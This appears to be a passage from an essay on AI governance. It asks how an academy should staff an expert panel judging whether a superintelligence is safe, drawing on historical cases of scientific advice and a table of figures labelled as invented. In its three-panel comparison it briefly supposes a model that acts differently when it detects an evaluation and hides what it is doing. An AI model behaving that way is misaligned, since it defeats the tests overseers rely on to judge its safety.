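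In *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, Hilgartner (2000) treats scientific advice as a form of theatre in which the academy controls what its audience sees. Its reports usually present scientific agreement in a single voice, and confidentiality hides the earlier arguments. The academy does publish descriptions of its procedures, which portray disinterested people following impersonal rules. Critics try to spoil the performance by emphasising uncertainty, staging disagreements between experts or alleging bias, sometimes using leaks from insiders.

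Hilgartner's three cases were all controversial, so they can't show how often academy reports fail. But they make it doubtful that written rules are enough to give a report authority, because reports from one institution with broadly similar rules fared so differently. Outsiders could also make it harder for a panel to present itself as united. Many alignment researchers argue in public online, so a critic could find years of disagreement between panel members without any leak. A member whose objections were overruled could quickly explain them to most of the field.

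*Democratisation of scientific advice* (Bal, Bijker and Hendriks, 2004) suggests a better version of the argument from procedure. It examines the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, through the history of ten council reports. The research drew on documents and about 80 interviews, and nine focus groups tested the early conclusions. The council had around 200 members but worked through temporary committees that could include non-members. The council paid for the research, so the study's favourable conclusions call for some caution.

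The council publishes the names of committee members but keeps their discussions confidential. One council secretary told the researchers that confidentiality helped to resist lobbying and encouraged members to speak openly. Bal and colleagues argue that the public needs a report that lets readers follow the evidence step by step, and that private discussion makes such a report possible. For instance, a committee on dyslexia had to deal with rival professions, and its report gave teachers, psychologists and neurologists each a place in a sequence from observation to diagnosis and treatment.

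That solution would be less useful for superintelligence. Several professions can share the work of helping a child with dyslexia, but a developer that wants to build a system and a campaigner who wants to stop it can't both get what they want.

Bal, Hendriks and Bijker (2002), in *Honderd jaar Gezondheidsraad*, attribute the Dutch Health Council's authority to the way it separates science from policy while also connecting them. They reject the common explanation that the council gets its authority simply by describing the state of knowledge as well as possible. *The paradox of scientific authority* (Bijker, Bal and Hendriks, 2009) develops their account and asks how scientific advice can be influential even when scientists' status is low. Collins (2010), reviewing the book in *Preserving a Space for Science in an Age of Democracy*, highlights one of its main points, that the council helps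 to define what counts as scientific deliberation when it chooses whom to consult.

Co-opting outsiders can change which systems are judged safe, even if the academy's rules stay the same. An academy that consults only people who study misalignment will mostly take "safe" to mean free of misalignment. A system that passes on that basis may fail once the academy also consults specialists in biological weapons.

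The Dutch researchers also set out who should take part in each of four types of problem. Technical experts from the usual disciplines are enough if the necessary evidence is available in principle. More complex problems need experts from outside those disciplines. If even they cannot remove the uncertainty, the people affected should help decide how much risk is acceptable, and if the problem depends on values, the public should take part from the outset. Superintelligence seems to be at least the third type, because a panel could agree that the chance of disaster was one in a thousand and still disagree about whether that was safe. An academy could reduce the difficulty by asking the panel to estimate the risk and leaving the government to decide how much is acceptable, but then the panel would not have told the government whether the system was safe. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific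 Advice* describes this as a double bind, in which experts become less useful if they avoid value judgments and risk their neutrality if they make them.

Good procedure still matters, because it gives the losing side fewer legitimate complaints. Collins suggests that representatives of the public should sometimes monitor private debates, even if a full account has to wait. An academy could let two or three such observers watch a superintelligence panel without letting them vote or disclose trade secrets. However, *Improving Scientific Advice to Government*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, warned that reforms meant to increase transparency and reduce bias may be weakening expert panels.

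### Authority from knowledge

The opposite view is that eminence and procedure are worth very little if nobody on the panel understands the subject:

1. A verdict deserves belief only if the people who gave it would probably have noticed if it was wrong.
2. For a frontier AI system, noticing some mistakes takes recent experience of alignment research.
3. Few academy members have that experience.
4. Therefore, a panel without outsiders has no authority on whether the system is safe.

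The Board on Medicine, which Bell declined to join, tested this argument within months of its first meeting. In December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first heart transplant, and American hospitals quickly followed. The board took up the subject on 2 February 1968 and published a statement before the end of the month. It concluded that a heart transplant was not yet "an accepted form of therapy, even as a heroic one", and that only hospitals with a full scientific team should attempt it.

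Francis Moore, a prominent Harvard surgeon, was shocked that the board had no surgeon and no immunologist with experience of heart transplants. Walsh McDermott, the board's chairman, replied that the board was a "disinterested group" trying to be helpful. Almost everyone else welcomed the board's statement. Nearly every major newspaper covered it, a senator put it in the Congressional Record, and a foundation gave the board $150,000.

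The board was also right. Surgeons around the world performed about 100 heart transplants in 1968, most of the patients died within months, and most hospitals soon stopped doing them. The operation became routine only in the 1980s, when better anti-rejection drugs were available. The board had no transplant surgeons, yet it was both reliable and widely accepted, so premise 1 or premise 2 must be too strong, at least for medicine.

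Defenders of the argument from knowledge have two good replies. First, the board knew more than one would guess from its membership list. Robert Glaser, who drafted the statement, was dean of Stanford's medical school and had contacted the doctors there who had just performed a transplant. Second, "not yet" was the easier verdict to reach. The board only had to notice that nobody had compared transplants with other treatments and that rejection was still a problem. To approve the operation for general use, it would have needed to know how long patients would live and which hospitals could look after them. The argument from knowledge is therefore much stronger against an all-member panel that says "safe" than against one that says "not yet safe".

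The board was also under pressure to say something that made it look useful. The press had attacked it for being inactive, and McDermott told its members that "we are trying to establish an institution". A superintelligence panel could face similar pressure. A cautious statement made the board look useful in 1968, but in another political climate an approval might do that instead.

The academy took nearly the opposite approach to staffing in 1974, when it asked the biochemist Paul Berg to lead a committee on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Several of the 11 scientists who signed the committee's letter were doing such research themselves, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic technique the year before and were not yet academy members. The signers asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria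 new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most experiments with precautions matched to the danger, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines based on this approach. The affair was very good for the academy's reputation among scientists. They could hardly accuse the committee of ignorance, and its members were asking to delay their own work.

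The committee had less standing with everyone else. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of the research at Harvard and MIT while a group of local citizens studied it. The citizens, who had no specialist knowledge, let it go ahead with extra safeguards. Their approval won acceptance that the specialists could not, and the dispute in the city mostly died down.

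An AI panel might not go as smoothly. Berg's committee asked for a pause and never had to certify that recombinant DNA was safe. Biologists could then start with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories and relax the rules as they learned more, whereas a mistake with the first superintelligence might leave no chance to try again. Most of the researchers also depended on public grants, which the government could withdraw. Most of the big money came after the letter. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In AI, the companies, salaries and shares existed before anyone proposed a panel.

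### Who steers the verdict

The Berg committee also raises the possibility that experts can take over a panel without anyone noticing. This is the argument for that view:

1. Panel members without the relevant knowledge depend on the specialists to choose the evidence and explain what it means.
2. The specialists may share interests or assumptions that the other members can't easily detect.
3. The specialists' interests and assumptions therefore shape the verdict.
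4. So the academy lends its name to a verdict that is really someone else's.

The sociologist Philip Selznick found something similar at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams, generated electricity and promoted better farming in a poor part of the American South. The agency's policy was to work through local institutions. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick called one part of this co-optation, which means absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence".

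In agriculture, the agency tried to protect its programme by working through the state agricultural colleges and their network of local advisers, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful farmers' lobby. This gave it valuable local support. But according to Selznick, the colleges also gained control of parts of the programme through their allies inside the agency. These allies steered the farm programme towards better-off farmers, opposed other federal agencies that the colleges saw as rivals, and helped reverse a policy of keeping wide strips of land around the reservoirs in public ownership.

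Selznick distinguished between sharing the appearance of power and sharing power itself. An academy that appointed one young alignment researcher to a panel of 15, mainly to look up to date, would be sharing only the appearance. It would come much closer to sharing power itself if it let developers choose some of the panellists because it needed access to their models. Appointing outsiders is not always co-opting in Selznick's sense, since an academy may want their knowledge without feeling threatened by them.

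*Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle for power. But Selznick studied only one agency and had to infer people's motives from documents and interviews. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis from SUNY Press, gives more weight to conflicts over the New Deal and to "ruthless domination" in the agency's early years. The farm lobby also had votes and friends in Congress, unlike an alignment researcher at a small nonprofit.

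The best objection to the argument is that specialists' interests often don't predict their conclusions. If Berg's committee had served only its members' careers, it would not have asked them to stop their own experiments. Specialists also disagree with each other, and a panel can hear several views.

A sceptic could answer that influence over the question matters as much as influence over the answer. The organisers of Asilomar left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people, and concentrated on whether laboratories could contain dangerous organisms. Biologists knew how to solve that problem, and solving it let them return to work. The heart-transplant statement similarly favoured its drafter's employer, Stanford, by recommending that only institutions like Stanford perform the operation. But Stanford's team was one of the few that kept going through the 1970s, and it did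 much to make transplants work. The advice was good even though it served Stanford's interests, so the fact that a specialist benefited from a verdict does not show that the verdict was wrong.

On a superintelligence panel, developers' staff might define safety as passing the tests they already run, while researchers who favour a halt might define it so strictly that no system could pass. An academy can limit this by settling the definition before it appoints specialists and publishing any later change with the reason for it. The specialists would still influence the verdict, as they are appointed to do, but people outside the panel could more easily see where they had.

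### The same verdict from three panels

Three hypothetical panels receive the same plan for building a superintelligence and follow the same rules. The first consists entirely of academy fellows from other fields. The second has eight company employees among its 15 members, and the third has eight alignment researchers from nonprofits. The figures in the first two columns below are invented, but they illustrate how much a panel's membership can affect the weight of its verdict.

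| Panel | Approves a safe plan | Approves an unsafe plan | Weight of "safe" | Weight of "not yet safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fellows | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Many company staff | 90% | 45% | 2 | 5.5 |
| Many nonprofit researchers | 40% | 5% | 8 | 1.6 |

The weight of "safe" is the first column divided by the second, and it multiplies the odds that the plan is safe, as in Goldman's example of expert X. The weight of "not yet safe" multiplies the odds that the plan is unsafe. For the company-heavy panel, the weight of "not yet safe" is 55% divided by 10%, or 5.5. A verdict is more convincing when it goes against the panel members' interests or expectations, such as a refusal from people who would gain from an approval or a "safe" from people who expected the worst.

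Suppose first that all three panels answer "not yet safe". The developer would attack the fellows as Moore attacked the Board on Medicine, by pointing out that none of them had ever trained a frontier model. The fellows' best answer would be to name missing evidence. If the developer never tested whether the model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, readers can see the gap without having to trust a chemist. The fellows' answer would be much weaker if their rejection depended on how to interpret an experiment, because the developer would have more expertise than the panel.

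The developer would probably accuse the company-heavy panel of blocking a competitor, since it could not accuse the panel of ignorance or hostility to AI. This complaint would be reasonable if the panel was judging only one company's plan, and the weight of 5.5 would then be far too high. The panel could answer by publishing the standard it used and having both its members and their employers commit to it. The employers would have to sign because employees usually can't make such promises for them.

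The developer would attack the nonprofit researchers by quoting old posts in which panel members called for a halt, and might mention that the same foundation funds many of them. The researchers could respond by pointing to a failure that other people can reproduce. If an independent laboratory runs the same test and the model again hides what it is doing, the researchers' opinions about AI no longer matter much. But if they rejected the plan because they expected problems to appear later, in more capable systems, there would be no result for others to reproduce, and the attack would do more damage.

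If the panels answer "safe", campaigners, alignment researchers and worried members of the public would object. They would ask how the fellows, who got most of their knowledge of the system from the developer, could have found a flaw that the developer had missed or concealed. The fellows could point to outside consultants and laboratories that had checked the evidence. That may be a good answer, but it moves the authority from the fellows to people who did not sign the report. An all-fellow panel without such help would have no good answer and should not approve the plan.

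The company-heavy panel might know the system best, but its approval might be the least credible. Opponents would point to the members' financial ties, as critics of the drug-waste committee did. The panel could respond by releasing its evidence and inviting hostile researchers to attack the system, though it might have to keep some of the evidence secret. Even if the approval were correct, distrust could keep the ban in place, because the *Statement on Superintelligence* also requires strong public buy-in.

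An approval from the nonprofit researchers would be the hardest to dismiss, especially if some of them had said publicly that they expected to refuse. Opponents could still suggest that the academy had picked unusually optimistic researchers, that some of them hoped for jobs at the developer, or that they all had the same blind spot. The academy could answer the first charge by publishing what each member had predicted before seeing the evidence, and the second by pointing to a ban on taking such jobs. To answer the third, it would need to show that specialists from other camps had tried and failed to refute the developer's case.

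The academy has to appoint the panel before it knows the verdict, so it can't choose the nonprofit panel just because its approvals would be convincing. In the invented figures, that panel rejects 60% of safe plans, and a developer would complain about its membership long before it met. A panel with members from several camps would be somewhat less persuasive than one whose members decided against their own interests or expectations. But both sides would have more reason to accept its verdict if neither could predict it from the membership list.
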